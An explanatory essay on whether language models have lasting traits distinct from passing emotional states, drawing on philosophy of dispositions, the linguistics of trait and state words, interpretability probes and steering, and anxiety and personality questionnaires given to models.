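# Whether language models have lasting traits distinct from passing emotional states

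## What traits and states are, and where a language model could hold them

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish traits from states. A trait, or disposition, is a lasting tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions, while a state is a temporary condition. Irritability is a trait and anger is a state, so someone can be irritable without being angry at the moment, or be placid and still get furious over a parking ticket. Cheerfulness and joy differ in a similar but looser way. A cheerful person tends to be in good spirits, while a joyful person usually has something to be joyful about at the moment.

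The same distinction seems to apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers instruct these models to play characters with a given temperament, and researchers look inside them for patterns of computation that correspond to emotions and character traits. When a model writes a curt reply, it might be prone to curtness with anyone who pushes it, or something earlier in the conversation might have made it temporarily curt. Researchers can investigate both possibilities by studying the model's behaviour and internal representations, without deciding whether it feels anything.

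### Emotions, moods and dispositions

Psychologists have tried to sort everyday words for feelings by their features. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, defines an emotion as an episode in which several bodily and mental systems change together because the person has judged some event relevant to a major concern. For example, a woman who hears an insult takes it as a slight, her pulse rises, her jaw sets, she is inclined to hit back, and she feels angry. A mood is more diffuse and usually weaker, and it can last for hours or days, often with no clear cause. Emotions are also about something, whereas moods typically are not (*Theories of Emotion*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Scherer calls traits with an emotional core "affect dispositions", which are tendencies to have certain moods more often than other people, or to react with certain emotions to slight provocation.

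He rates each kind on several features. The ratings are his assumptions, not measurements, but three of them show the contrast well.

| Kind | Tied to a particular event | Speed of change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday emotion (angry) | very high | very high | low |
| Mood (gloomy) | low | medium | high |
| Affect disposition (irritable) | very low | very low | very high |

Emotions and moods both count as states here, since both last for a time and then pass. A single word can often name either a state or a trait. Scherer gives "irritable" and "anxious" as examples, and he lists "cheerful" among the moods, although English speakers also use it to describe character. Ryle (1949) had earlier made the same observation about "embarrassed" in *The Concept of Mind*. A man may be embarrassed for a few minutes, or he may be someone who is embarrassed whenever he is praised. "Ireland is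 rainy" can likewise describe this morning's weather or the climate. The wording around a descriptor, called its frame, often shows which is meant. For example, "is an irritable person" presents irritability as a trait, while "is feeling irritable" presents it as a state.

### Why a disposition is a conditional claim

On Ryle's account of dispositions, to call a glass brittle is to say that if something struck it, it would fly into pieces. This can be true of a glass that nobody ever drops. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

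Ryle extends the analysis to character. To call a man vain is to say that he does what he thinks will win admiration whenever he sees a chance to win it. This claim covers every such occasion, so it does not report a single episode. Likewise, an irritable man is likely to get angry whenever someone crosses him, and this can be true of him while he is asleep or enjoying a party.

Traits and states also differ in how they explain behavior. The glass broke because a stone hit it and because it was brittle, and a full explanation needs both the event and the lasting property. Suppose a man shouts at a colleague who has interrupted him. The interruption is the event, and his irritability may be the lasting property. But he may instead be an even-tempered man who has been angry since breakfast, and a bystander who sees only the shouting cannot tell which he is.

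Most human traits are more complicated than brittleness because they appear in many ways. Ryle's example is the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to put her in many situations to convey her particular kind of pride. An experimenter who tries one provocation and records one kind of response therefore learns little about a trait.

Later philosophers found two weaknesses in this account that matter for language models. The first is in the if-then formula. A glass packed in thick foam would survive a fall, yet it is still brittle. Counterexamples like this, in which something interferes between the trigger and the response, have persuaded many philosophers that the simple formula fails. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* credits the best-known ones to Martin (1994) and Bird (1998). Post-training, the further training that turns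 a text predictor into an assistant, could act like the foam. If it suppresses rude replies, a model might have a tendency towards anger that its output never shows.

The other weakness is Ryle's claim that a disposition, being a proneness, is the wrong type of thing to be an inner occurrence. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, replied that this confuses the meaning of a mental word with the nature of the thing it names. If-then sentences may capture everything people mean by "irritable", but something going on inside an irritable person could still make those sentences true. Alston seems right, since chemists explained what makes sugar soluble without changing what "soluble" means. So it makes sense to look for an internal pattern behind a model's trait, although the concept of a trait does not guarantee that there is one.

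### The calm-against-provoked test

If a trait is a conditional tendency and a state is a condition that already holds, they should affect behaviour differently. A researcher could test this by asking a model to play a character in a calm situation, where a stranger asks the time, and in a provoking one, where a stranger pushes into the queue and sneers. The researcher would vary the description of the character and score the hostility of each reply from 0 to 10. Invented numbers illustrate the expected pattern.

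| Description of the character | Calm situation | Provoking situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Angry now | 4 | 7 |
| Irritable person | 1 | 7 |

Anger adds three points in both situations, while irritability adds three points only in the provoking one. An experimenter who ran only the provoking situation would find that both descriptions had the same effect. To measure the difference, an experimenter can take the rise from calm to provoked with the description and subtract the rise without it. This gives (7 − 4) − (4 − 1) = 0 for the angry character and (7 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 3 for the irritable one. Statisticians call the second pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of the description depends on the situation.

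Real data will rarely be so clean. Ryle counted moods as liabilities, meaning that a sulky person is ready to react in sulky ways whenever an occasion arises. An angry person also takes offence faster than a calm one, so the angry row might read 4 and 9, and the interaction would then no longer be unique to traits. The calm situation separates the two better, because a state should raise hostility there and a trait should raise it little. Ryle also thought that a mood affects most of what a person does while it lasts, including work, play and talk. If a model's anger is a state, traces of it should therefore appear in a task unrelated to the insult.

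Traits can also be hard to distinguish from states. On Scherer's definition, an irritable person is in irritable moods more often, so the average in calm situations will gradually rise over many trials. Cheerfulness is even harder to distinguish because almost any situation might trigger it. The test works best for a trait with a narrow trigger, and it needs a scale with room at the top. If the sneering stranger provokes a 9 from everyone, the descriptions can't raise the score any further.

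### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers, often dozens, then revises in turn. The numbers at a given layer for a given token are the model's activations there. A large model has thousands of activations per token at each layer, so we can think of them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

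Within a layer, an operation called attention lets the computation at one token use the activations of earlier tokens, so a reply can depend on an insult from twenty pages before. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Computations in the top layer can therefore affect the rest of the conversation only through the choice of the next token.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how each layer revises its input. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed, so a conversation doesn't change them. Activations are the values the model computes from the text of one conversation. They are discarded when it ends, though some systems store them for a while to save time. The model would compute the same values again from the same text. The next conversation starts from the weights and whatever text the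 developer or user supplies.

This arrangement makes traits easier to place in a model than states. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) starts from Aristotle's contrast between *pathē*, which are passing emotions, and *hexis*, a stable disposition, and asks what either could be in such a system. A single pass through the layers runs straight forward, with no internal cycle that could settle into a mood. The model has something like a history only because its output becomes part of its next input. Zare argues that without memory, talk of states towards which a model is drawn describes "the shape of a single conditional distribution", that is, how probable each continuation is for a given text. That is very close to a disposition in Ryle's sense, since the weights fix what the model would be likely to write in response to any given text. A trait is a regularity in those likely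 responses across different texts, whereas a state requires something to carry over from one token to the next.

Zare argues that current models lack character because character requires a stake in one's own continued functioning, a remembered history and a unified model of oneself. Character in this sense is more than a trait, since glass has the trait of being brittle without meeting any of these conditions.

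### Directions, similarity, probes and steering

Researchers who look for anger or irritability inside a model usually look for a direction in the space of activations, also called a vector. The simplest way to find one for anger is to subtract the model's average activations on calm passages from its average activations on angry ones. Imagine a model with only two activation numbers per token. Three angry passages produce the activations (5, 4), (7, 5) and (6, 6), whose average is (6, 5). Three calm passages produce (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), whose average is (2, 2). The anger vector is the difference between the averages, (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3). Averaging matters because each passage also has a topic, a style and a length, and much of their effect cancels out if the two sets are alike in everything except anger. If the sets differ in other ways, those differences end up in the vector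 too.

To compare two vectors, researchers use cosine similarity, which measures whether they point the same way regardless of their lengths. Multiply the vectors number by number, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose the same procedure, run on passages about irritable people, gives (3, 4). Both this vector and the anger vector have length 5, so their cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The anger vector has a cosine of 0 with (−3, 4) and −1 with (−4, −3), which points the opposite way. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine close to 0, so even a modest value may be well above chance. High values can be inflated if a researcher subtracts the same calm passages from both the angry and the irritable ones, because whatever sets calm text apart, such as its pleasant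 tone, then enters both vectors and makes them more alike.

A probe is a simple measure or classifier that reads a property from activations. One can build a probe for anger by measuring how far an activation lies along the anger vector. The calm average scores (4 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 5 = 2.8 and the angry average scores 7.8, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 5.3. A new passage with the activation (4, 5) scores 6.2, so the probe classifies it as angry.

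A probe that successfully detects anger may be picking up words associated with anger and not the concept itself. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a check on one part of that evidence, the claim that these representations encode the concept of an emotion and not merely words that go with it. The check used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. Averages of these vectors were also enough to decode emotions, on new topics and in stories that never named the emotion. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Directions from whole stories beat the vectors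 of the emotion words themselves, but by only 0.04 to 0.13 in AUC, a measure of how reliably a score ranks true cases above false ones, on which guessing scores 0.5.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researcher adds the vector to the activations while the model runs. In the two-number example, adding (4, 3) to the average calm activation (2, 2) gives (6, 5), the average angry one, and adding half the vector moves it halfway there. If the replies become more hostile, the direction has a causal influence on them, which the probe alone could not establish. Steering does not by itself show whether the direction stands for a trait or a state. The researcher typically adds the same vector at every token, in calm and provoking passages alike. Depending on how the rest of the network processes it, the replies may become hostile in both kinds of passage or only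 in the provoking ones, so the researcher has to test both to find out which happens.

### Where a trait could reside

The weights are the most durable place for a trait. A tendency there is present in every conversation until someone trains the model again. It need not be active during a calm conversation. For example, the weights may make an insult produce angry activations more readily than it would in another model.

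A developer can also write the trait into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The line "You are an irritable shopkeeper" gives the model an irritable temperament for as long as it stays in the prompt. If the developer deletes the line and starts a new conversation, the temperament disappears, although the weights have not changed. Zare regards such a persona as an adjustable setting, not a commitment that maintains itself.

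Earlier text in the conversation can have the same effect without any instruction. If the model has already written three snappish replies, attention gives it access to them as it writes the fourth, and the most probable continuation is another snappish reply. Memory features in commercial assistants usually work this way too, by saving notes about past conversations and inserting them into new ones as additional tokens. Zare asks whether a retrieved memory ever does more than add tokens, for instance by persistently changing the system's expectations.

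The last possibility is a persistent activation, in which an anger direction stays raised from token to token after the insult, even while the model writes about something unrelated. This would be the closest equivalent in a model to a person staying angry for a while, and a tendency to stay in that condition for long stretches might look like a trait from the outside. Recall of earlier text could also produce an angry reply ten paragraphs after the insult. But during a neutral passage about train times, a persistent activation would still register on a probe for anger, whereas the probe should read close to normal if the model only recalls the insult when it becomes relevant. Several research groups have run experiments of roughly this kind on real models.

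### Words, behaviour and representations

Whether models distinguish traits from states is three questions, about words, behaviour and representations. The first is whether English speakers, in speech and writing, use words like "irritable" to describe character and words like "angry" to describe the moment. The second is whether a model's replies pass the calm-against-provoked test. The third is whether a model's activations for a trait are distinct from those for the matching state.

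An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. People may agree about the words, yet a model playing an "irritable" character may snap at everyone, even a stranger who asks the time. A model may also behave correctly in both situations while having only a single anger direction, which the word "irritable" makes easier to trigger. Different activations are weak evidence by themselves, because "She is an irritable person" and "she is feeling irritable" contain different words, and a probe that tells them apart may have detected only the word "person". A fairer comparison would train the probe on many other descriptors in the two frames, then test it on sentences that express the same contrast in new words, such as "she has always had a short fuse" and "she has been snapping at people since lunch".

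## Which English words name traits and which name states

English has thousands of words for describing people, and many of them can describe either a person's character or a passing condition. Psychologists began sorting these words in the 1930s because they wanted a full list of the ways personalities can differ. Linguists arrived at a similar division in the 1970s by studying which sentences sound odd. Language models learn from text written by English speakers, so there is little reason to expect them to distinguish traits from states more sharply than those speakers do.

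### Sorting the dictionary

In *Trait-Names* (1936), Allport and Odbert listed every term in Webster's unabridged New International Dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They found 17,953 and sorted them into four columns.

| Column | Terms | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable traits | 4,504 | 25% | aggressive, sociable |
| Temporary moods and activities | 4,541 | 25% | frantic, rejoicing |
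| Social and moral judgements | 5,226 | 29% | worthy |
| Physique, abilities and doubtful cases | 3,682 | 21% | lean |

*Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023) recounts that Allport and Odbert suggested psychologists keep only the first column, because only those words referred to real and stable tendencies in behaviour. Cattell built his influential list of traits from that column in the 1940s. Words for temporary states slightly outnumbered words for traits, but they dropped out of this line of research.

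Allport and Odbert admitted that their columns overlap. They listed "fearful" as a trait and "afraid" as a state, which fits the most common use of each word, but "fearful" can also describe a passing state, as when a child gives a dog a fearful look and is bold an hour later. Judgement words such as "worthy" also overlap with traits, since people usually call someone worthy because of that person's character. Norman (1967) sorted a slightly longer list of 18,125 terms into finer categories and counted only about 15% as stable traits, compared with Allport and Odbert's 25%. Much of that difference must come from the sorting rules, since the two lists were nearly the same.

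### What people take a trait to be

Chaplin, John and Goldberg (1988), in *Conceptions of States and Traits*, asked what ordinary people mean by a trait or a state. Raters judged how well various descriptors fitted each category. They also rated how long the thing each descriptor names lasts, how stable it is and whether its cause lies in the person or the situation, among other attributes. The clearest traits were rated as stable, long-lasting and caused by something in the person, while the clearest states were rated as temporary, brief and caused by the situation. People also wanted to see a behaviour more often, and in more kinds of situation, before attributing a trait than before attributing a state.

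The raters' judgements shaded gradually from clear traits to clear states, so Chaplin, John and Goldberg describe the two as categories defined by prototypes. A prototype is a best example, and other things belong to the category to the degree that they resemble it. Most familiar prototypes are close to the average for their category. A robin is a good example of a bird partly because it is neither very large nor flightless. The prototypes of traits and states, according to the paper, are extremes instead. The best example of a trait is as stable as possible, much as the best example of a diet food has no calories.

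Chaplin, John and Goldberg explain this by what the concepts of trait and state are for. Knowing that a colleague is irritable helps people predict his behaviour next week from his past behaviour, while knowing that he is angry about a cancelled train lets them look for a way to change the situation. Extreme cases serve each purpose best. For example, a perfectly stable tendency would be the most useful for prediction.

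The attributes usually occur together, but not always. A man might be snappish for two years because of a bad back. The duration suggests a trait, but the snappishness is caused by an injury and would go away with treatment. A woman might turn gloomy for an hour on most evenings, whatever has happened that day. Each episode is brief, but the pattern is stable and seems to come from within her. On a prototype view, there may be no right answer about which category such cases belong to, and people would be expected to hesitate over them.

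These attributes also leave out the conditional part of a disposition, which was central to Ryle's account. A man who has felt angry continuously for ten years meets the duration requirement, but his anger is still a state, though he may also be irritable. Duration is therefore a useful clue to whether a word names a trait, but the calm-against-provoked test distinguishes traits from states more accurately.

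### Feeling angry and being angry

The psychologists Ortony, Clore and Foss had the narrower aim of finding out which words name emotions. *The Referential Structure of the Affective Lexicon* (1987) examined about 500 words that earlier researchers had used as emotion terms, and argued that many of them do not name emotions. "Abandoned", for instance, describes something other people have done. On their analysis, the best emotion words name a mental condition that is clearly a state and consists mainly of feeling rather than thought or behaviour.

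Their test compares "feeling X" with "being X". Feeling neglected is an emotional condition, but a person can be neglected without noticing it, as when a firm quietly stops answering a customer's letters. Feeling angry and being angry, however, both sound like emotions. If a word names an emotion only after "feeling", the emotional meaning comes from the verb.

The same three psychologists tested 585 words this way in a companion paper, *The Psychological Foundations of the Affective Lexicon* (1987). They presented each word with "feeling" and with "being" and asked people how confident they were that each phrase named an emotion. Words for emotional states got high ratings in both forms. Words for outside circumstances, such as "neglected", got much higher ratings with "feeling" than with "being". Words for bodily conditions such as sleepiness got low ratings in both, so "feeling" does not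 turn every word into an emotion.

This test separates emotions from other conditions, so it does not identify traits directly. A low rating for "being X" could mean X is a trait, a circumstance or a kind of behaviour. A third phrase, "an X person", helps identify the traits. The table shows six words in all three phrases. Its entries are illustrative judgements, not ratings from the study.

| Word | "Feeling X" | "Being X" | "An X person" |
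|---|---|---|---|
| angry | emotion | emotion | someone who is often angry |
| irritated | emotion | emotion | sounds odd |
| joyful | emotion | emotion | someone who is often joyful |
| cheerful | mood | mood or behaviour | trait |
| irritable | mood | mood or trait | trait |
| kind | sounds odd | behaviour or trait | trait |

"Irritated" names a state. It describes the effect of something that has irritated the person, and it is hard to use as a description of character. "Kind" names a trait, though it can also describe single acts, and there is no obvious emotion of kindness. "Irritable" has the same ending as "breakable", which means liable to be affected in some way, so the word's parts express a disposition. But English speakers also say "I'm feeling irritable", and they seem to mean that they have a temporary disposition to be annoyed more easily than usual.

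That last reading complicates the two-way division. A person who is irritable only this morning could give the same results on the calm-against-provoked test as a permanently irritable one, so an observer would have to come back the next day to tell them apart.

### Two kinds of predicate

Linguists draw a related distinction between kinds of predicate, the part of a sentence that says something about its subject. Carlson (1977), in *Reference to Kinds in English*, proposed that individual-level predicates, such as "is intelligent", apply to an individual as a whole, while stage-level predicates, such as "is drunk", apply to a stage of that individual, which is roughly the individual during a stretch of time.

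The difference affects which sentences sound natural and what they mean:

- "Firemen are available" can mean that some firemen are free at the moment, whereas "Firemen are altruistic" can only be about firemen in general.
- "There are firemen available" is good English, while "There are firemen altruistic" is not.
- "I saw him drunk" is fine, and "I saw him intelligent" is very odd.

Kratzer (1995), in *Stage-Level and Individual-Level Predicates*, a paper that had circulated since 1988, offered an explanation of such contrasts. She compared "When Mary speaks French, she speaks it well", which sounds normal, with "When Mary knows French, she knows it well", which does not. A "when" sentence of this kind contains a hidden "always", and "always" needs a set of cases to range over. On her proposal, stage-level predicates such as "speaks French" have an extra slot for an occasion. The first sentence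 can therefore be written as a claim about every occasion *e*:

for every *e*: if Mary speaks French in *e*, then Mary speaks French well in *e*

"When Mary knows French, she knows it well" is odd because its implied "always" has nothing to range over. "Knows French" doesn't take an occasion as an argument, and Mary is one particular person. "When a Moroccan knows French, she knows it well" is acceptable because "always" can range over Moroccans.

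The analysis gives a simple test for emotion words. "When Anna is angry, she slams doors" sounds normal and describes occasions when she is angry. "When Anna is irritable, she skips lunch" sounds just as normal, but it has to mean her irritable days rather than a trait, because the sentence is about one person and only the occasions can vary. The trait reading is possible again in "When a waiter is irritable, customers stop coming", which could be about waiters with a bad temper. So whether "irritable" can name a trait depends on the sentence, even when the constructions are nearly the same.

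The grammatical distinction seems to depend on whether speakers treat a condition as tied to particular occasions, and how long the condition lasts is only a rough guide to that. Death is permanent, yet "I never want to see him dead" is as natural as "I never want to see him drunk". "I saw him young" sounds wrong, even though youth is temporary.

Kratzer thought that a dictionary could not permanently settle which words name traits and which name states. Having brown hair is normally an individual-level property, but if someone dyed her hair every other day, it would become a stage-level property. The classification changes with what the speaker knows about the person, even though the words "brown hair" stay the same.

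The tests also do not always agree. Fernald (1999) reviewed the constructions linguists had used to support the distinction and concluded that their effects are not uniform. In his view, rival theories differ partly because each treats a different subset of the data as central. This weakens any claim that English has exactly two classes of predicate, but it casts less doubt on clear contrasts, such as that between "drunk" and "intelligent", which every theory has to explain.

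### Whether the division is arbitrary

In *On the Arbitrary Distinction Between States and Traits*, Allen and Potkay (1981) argued that calling a word a trait word or a state word is only a convention. They pointed out that researchers often use the same adjectives to measure both and change only the time instructions, asking about today to get a "state" score, for example, or about life in general to get a "trait" score.

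Norman's count of traits differed greatly from Allport and Odbert's, and the raters in the study by Chaplin, John and Goldberg found no sharp boundary between traits and states. Saucier, in *Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, likewise places personality attributes and passing conditions towards different ends of a continuum of predicates. He also counts nouns such as "cynic" and "jerk" as personality attributes, and these are hard to use for a passing state. After one doubtful remark from a stranger, people might say that he was being cynical, but they wouldn't call him a cynic.

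However, a distinction can have a gradual boundary without being arbitrary. People can tell a child from an adult even though adolescence has no exact first day. The changed time instructions also count against Allen and Potkay's conclusion, because changing them would be pointless unless people understood that being irritable today differs from being irritable in general. The objection does show that a fixed list of trait words and state words would misclassify many sentences.

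An alternative is to ask how much of each a measurement contains. *New Approaches to Characterize Psychological Traits and States* treats variation in this way, as a mixture of stable differences between people and fluctuations within each person. Suppose two people rate themselves from 0 to 7 on four days:

| | Anna's ratings | Ben's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 2, 1, 3, 2 |
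| Angry | 1, 7, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 5, 1 |

For "irritable", Anna averages 6 and Ben averages 2, and neither moves far from that average. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of all eight ratings is 4.5, and the difference between the two people accounts for 4 of this, or 89%. For "angry", the averages are 3 and 2, and the difference between the two people accounts for only 0.25 of the total variance of 4.75, or about 5%. In these invented data, "irritable" works mostly as a trait word and "angry" mostly as a state word, though the ratings for both reflect some of each. A real study would need many more people and days, and its result would depend on how eventful those days were.

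In ordinary speech, the rest of the sentence often shows whether a word names a trait or a state. "Angry" normally names a state, but in "He is an angry man" it describes the man's character. Allport and Odbert had to classify each word without a sentence around it, so the overlap between their categories probably overstates how often readers are confused.

Some words switch between trait and state readings more easily than others. "He is irritable by nature" and "He is irritable today" both sound normal, but "He is irritated by nature" sounds like a mistake. A researcher comparing the two readings of a single word would therefore do better with "irritable" or "cheerful" than with "irritated" or "kind".

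Context does not always show whether a word names a trait or a state. In "She was irritable when I met her", "irritable" most likely describes a temporary mood, but a speaker who met her only once may mean it as a judgement of her character. "You are irritable", which could easily be a line in a prompt to a model, does not indicate how long the irritability is supposed to last.

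## Questionnaires that ask models about a state or a trait

Psychologists can design a questionnaire to measure a trait or a state by telling people which period to think about. The best-known example is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which Charles Spielberger and his colleagues wrote to measure passing and lasting anxiety separately. Researchers have given the STAI and many personality tests to language models, but they disagree about what the answers measure.

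### "Right now" and "generally"

The STAI has two forms of 20 items each. On the state form, people rate how well statements such as "I feel at ease" and "I feel upset" describe them right now, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"). On the trait form, they rate how often statements such as "I lack self-confidence" are true of them, from 1 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"). The forms therefore differ in whether people rate intensity or frequency, as well as in the period covered. The examples come from *Nature-Based Guided Imagery as an Intervention for State Anxiety*, which used both forms to screen volunteers. Each form gives a total between 20 and 80, with calm statements such as "I feel at ease" scored in reverse.

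*Examining the potential of VR program Tilt Brush in reducing anxiety* describes trait anxiety as a tendency to see situations as threatening, and so to feel state anxiety under stress. This is a conditional claim, like Ryle's claim about the vain man, but the trait form does not test how people respond to stress. A steady woman with a frightening job may report frequent anxiety, while a timid man who has arranged a quiet life may report very little. To find out which is more prone to anxiety, a psychologist would have to put both under the same stress and give them the state form.

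### GPT-4 and the traumatic stories

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the state form but not the trait form. In the baseline condition, GPT-4 received only the instructions and an item. In the second condition, it first received a first-person story of about 300 words about a trauma such as a car accident, a natural disaster or an ambush. In the third, the story was followed by a relaxation exercise of similar length, which described, for example, a sunset or the sensations of the body. The team wrote five versions of the story and five of the exercise.

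| Text before each item | Average score | Usual label for a person with this score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | no or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | high anxiety |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | on the border of moderate and high |

All five stories raised the score, from 61.6 for the accident to 77.2 for a military trauma. The relaxation exercises varied more in their effect. One that GPT-4 wrote for chatbots lowered the average to 35.6, while a winter scene lowered it only to 54. A neutral passage about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any traumatic story did, and a neutral page from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any relaxation exercise did. So the effect depended on the content of the texts and not just on the 300 extra words.

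The team gave GPT-4 each item in a separate call, with the story repeated in front of it. GPT-4 processed the story 20 times, answered one item each time, and carried nothing over between calls, so the higher scores do not reflect anxiety that lasted through the questionnaire. Without the story, the call is identical to the baseline call, so the expected score immediately returns to about 31. The relaxation exercise did not show recovery over time either, because the traumatic story was still in the prompt, with a calmer text after it.

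The experiment therefore shows that context affected GPT-4's answers. It doesn't show that GPT-4 became a more anxious model, or that anything like a mood lasted inside it. GPT-4 may have answered as the narrator of the story. Someone who has just crawled out of a wrecked car would be tense, so a good text predictor would choose a high rating for "I am tense". Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor for the scores.

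However, the size of the rise does reflect something lasting. GPT-4's weights make its answers shift by about 37 points after these stories, and this reactivity is a disposition in Ryle's sense. A researcher could test whether other models react more or less strongly by giving them the same texts. Coda-Forno and colleagues had already done something similar in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023). According to Ben-Zion and colleagues, that study found that six of twelve models answered anxiety questionnaires consistently, and that all six reported more anxiety after anxiety-inducing prompts than after neutral ones.

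Adding the trait form would make the experiment more informative. A car crash makes people anxious for a while, but their anxiety just afterward is a poor guide to how they generally feel. If GPT-4's answers reflect this difference, the story should raise its "right now" ratings a lot and its "generally" ratings only a little. If both rose by 37 points, the two forms would be measuring the same thing in GPT-4, despite their different instructions.

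### Splitting a score into lasting and passing parts

Psychologists have a statistical framework for scores that mix traits and states, called latent state-trait theory. It treats each score as a sum:

score = lasting component + occasion component + error

The lasting component is a person's usual level. The occasion component is how far the person is from that level on a particular day, and the error covers random measurement mistakes, such as a misread item. Suppose psychologists measure many people's anxiety on several days and find that the lasting component has a variance of 6, the occasion component 3 and the error 1. If the components are independent, the total variance is 10, so 60% of it comes from lasting differences between people, 30% from the occasion and 10% from error.

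We can estimate the sizes of the components from correlations, even though nobody observes the components directly. Two scores from the same person on different days share only the lasting component, so across people they should correlate at 6/10 = 0.6. Two equivalent tests on the same day also share the occasion component, so they should correlate at (6 + 3)/10 = 0.9. The difference, 0.3, is the share of the variance that comes from the occasion.

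*Risk and protection factors of mental stress among medical staff* reports a reliability of 0.90 for a German translation of the STAI state form, but a correlation of only 0.43 when people take the form again later. If the 0.90 describes consistency on a single occasion, roughly 43% of the variation in scores is lasting, 47% comes from the occasion and 10% is error. People's answers about "right now" therefore still depend a good deal on what they are usually like.

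To apply the theory to language models, a researcher has to decide what counts as a person. The obvious choice is to count each set of weights as one person, so GPT-4 is one and a rival model is another. The experiment with traumatic stories then had only one participant, and nobody could compute a lasting share from it because that share describes differences between persons. Alternatively, the researcher could count each character described in a system prompt as a person. One model could then provide any number of persons, but the lasting component would belong to the descriptions as much as to the model.

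It is just as hard to decide what counts as an occasion. Many researchers set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to 0. Identical prompts then produce nearly identical answers, so a questionnaire repeated in a fresh conversation gives an almost perfectly stable score simply because of that setting. Changing the context makes scores less stable. Suppose model A scores 30 with no story and 70 after a traumatic story, while model B scores 40 and 80. With no story, all the variance is between the models. With both contexts included, the total variance is 425 and the variance between the models is 25, or about 6%. Yet model B scores ten points higher in both contexts, so the lasting difference between the models has not changed. The share of variance attributed to traits therefore means little unless the researcher also states which contexts served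 as occasions.

The choice of occasions also matters in studies of people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applied latent state-trait theory to posts on Reddit, a website made up of themed discussion boards. Its dataset, Chameleon, contains three posts by each of 1,667 users, each from a different board. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, filled in 26 psychological scales for each post as if it were the post's author. About 74% of the variance in these ratings was within users and 26% was between them. These figures describe the human users as GPT-4o rated them, so they are not evidence about how much of a model's own behaviour comes from traits.

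The 74% is also an upper limit on the effect of the users' states, because it includes measurement error. In the example with variances of 6, 3 and 1, the same method would count the error with the states and report 40% within persons, not 30%. Harry and colleagues argue that the within-user variance is not just noise, since the split was similar for all 26 scales and for both extraction methods. But the two methods' scores on individual scales had an average correlation of only 0.06. Their overall profiles of a post agreed much better, at 0.71, though this could be partly because some scales run higher than others for almost everyone. A large part of the 74% may therefore be error. A user will also sound different when writing about a breakup on one board and a tax bill on another, so a sample of similar posts might have given traits a larger share.

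### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Most questionnaire studies of models have used the Big Five personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, the closest of these to trait anxiety, is a tendency to worry and get upset easily. People taking a typical inventory rate how far they agree with statements such as "I worry about things". There are usually also reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool", where agreeing lowers the neuroticism score.

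Reverse-keyed items guard against people who agree with everything, and models seem to need this precaution more than people do. Researchers noticed early on that models sometimes agree with both an item and its opposite, a problem that *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* raised against the use of such tests. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured its extent. Their model of a single answer is

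x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait and *b* is response bias, a tendency to choose higher or lower numbers whatever the item is about. The term ε is error, and *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way.

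Suppose an anxious person and a yes-saying model answer two items on a scale from 1 to 5, with no error:

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Yes-saying model | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the answers, which for the person is 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4. The bias estimate is the average answer minus the midpoint, which for the model is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. If the questionnaire had contained only "I worry about things", the person and the model would have had the same neuroticism score.

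Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Of these, 46 had publicly available weights and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The team presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature 0. For comparison, they used the answers of 20,993 people to the same inventory.

They then compared each respondent's average on the ordinary items with the average on the reverse-keyed items. The two averages should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because respondents who agree that they worry will disagree that they keep their cool, and positively if respondents differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models. In their framework, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, so bias accounts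 for 9% of the variance for people and 84% for models. Across all five dimensions, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

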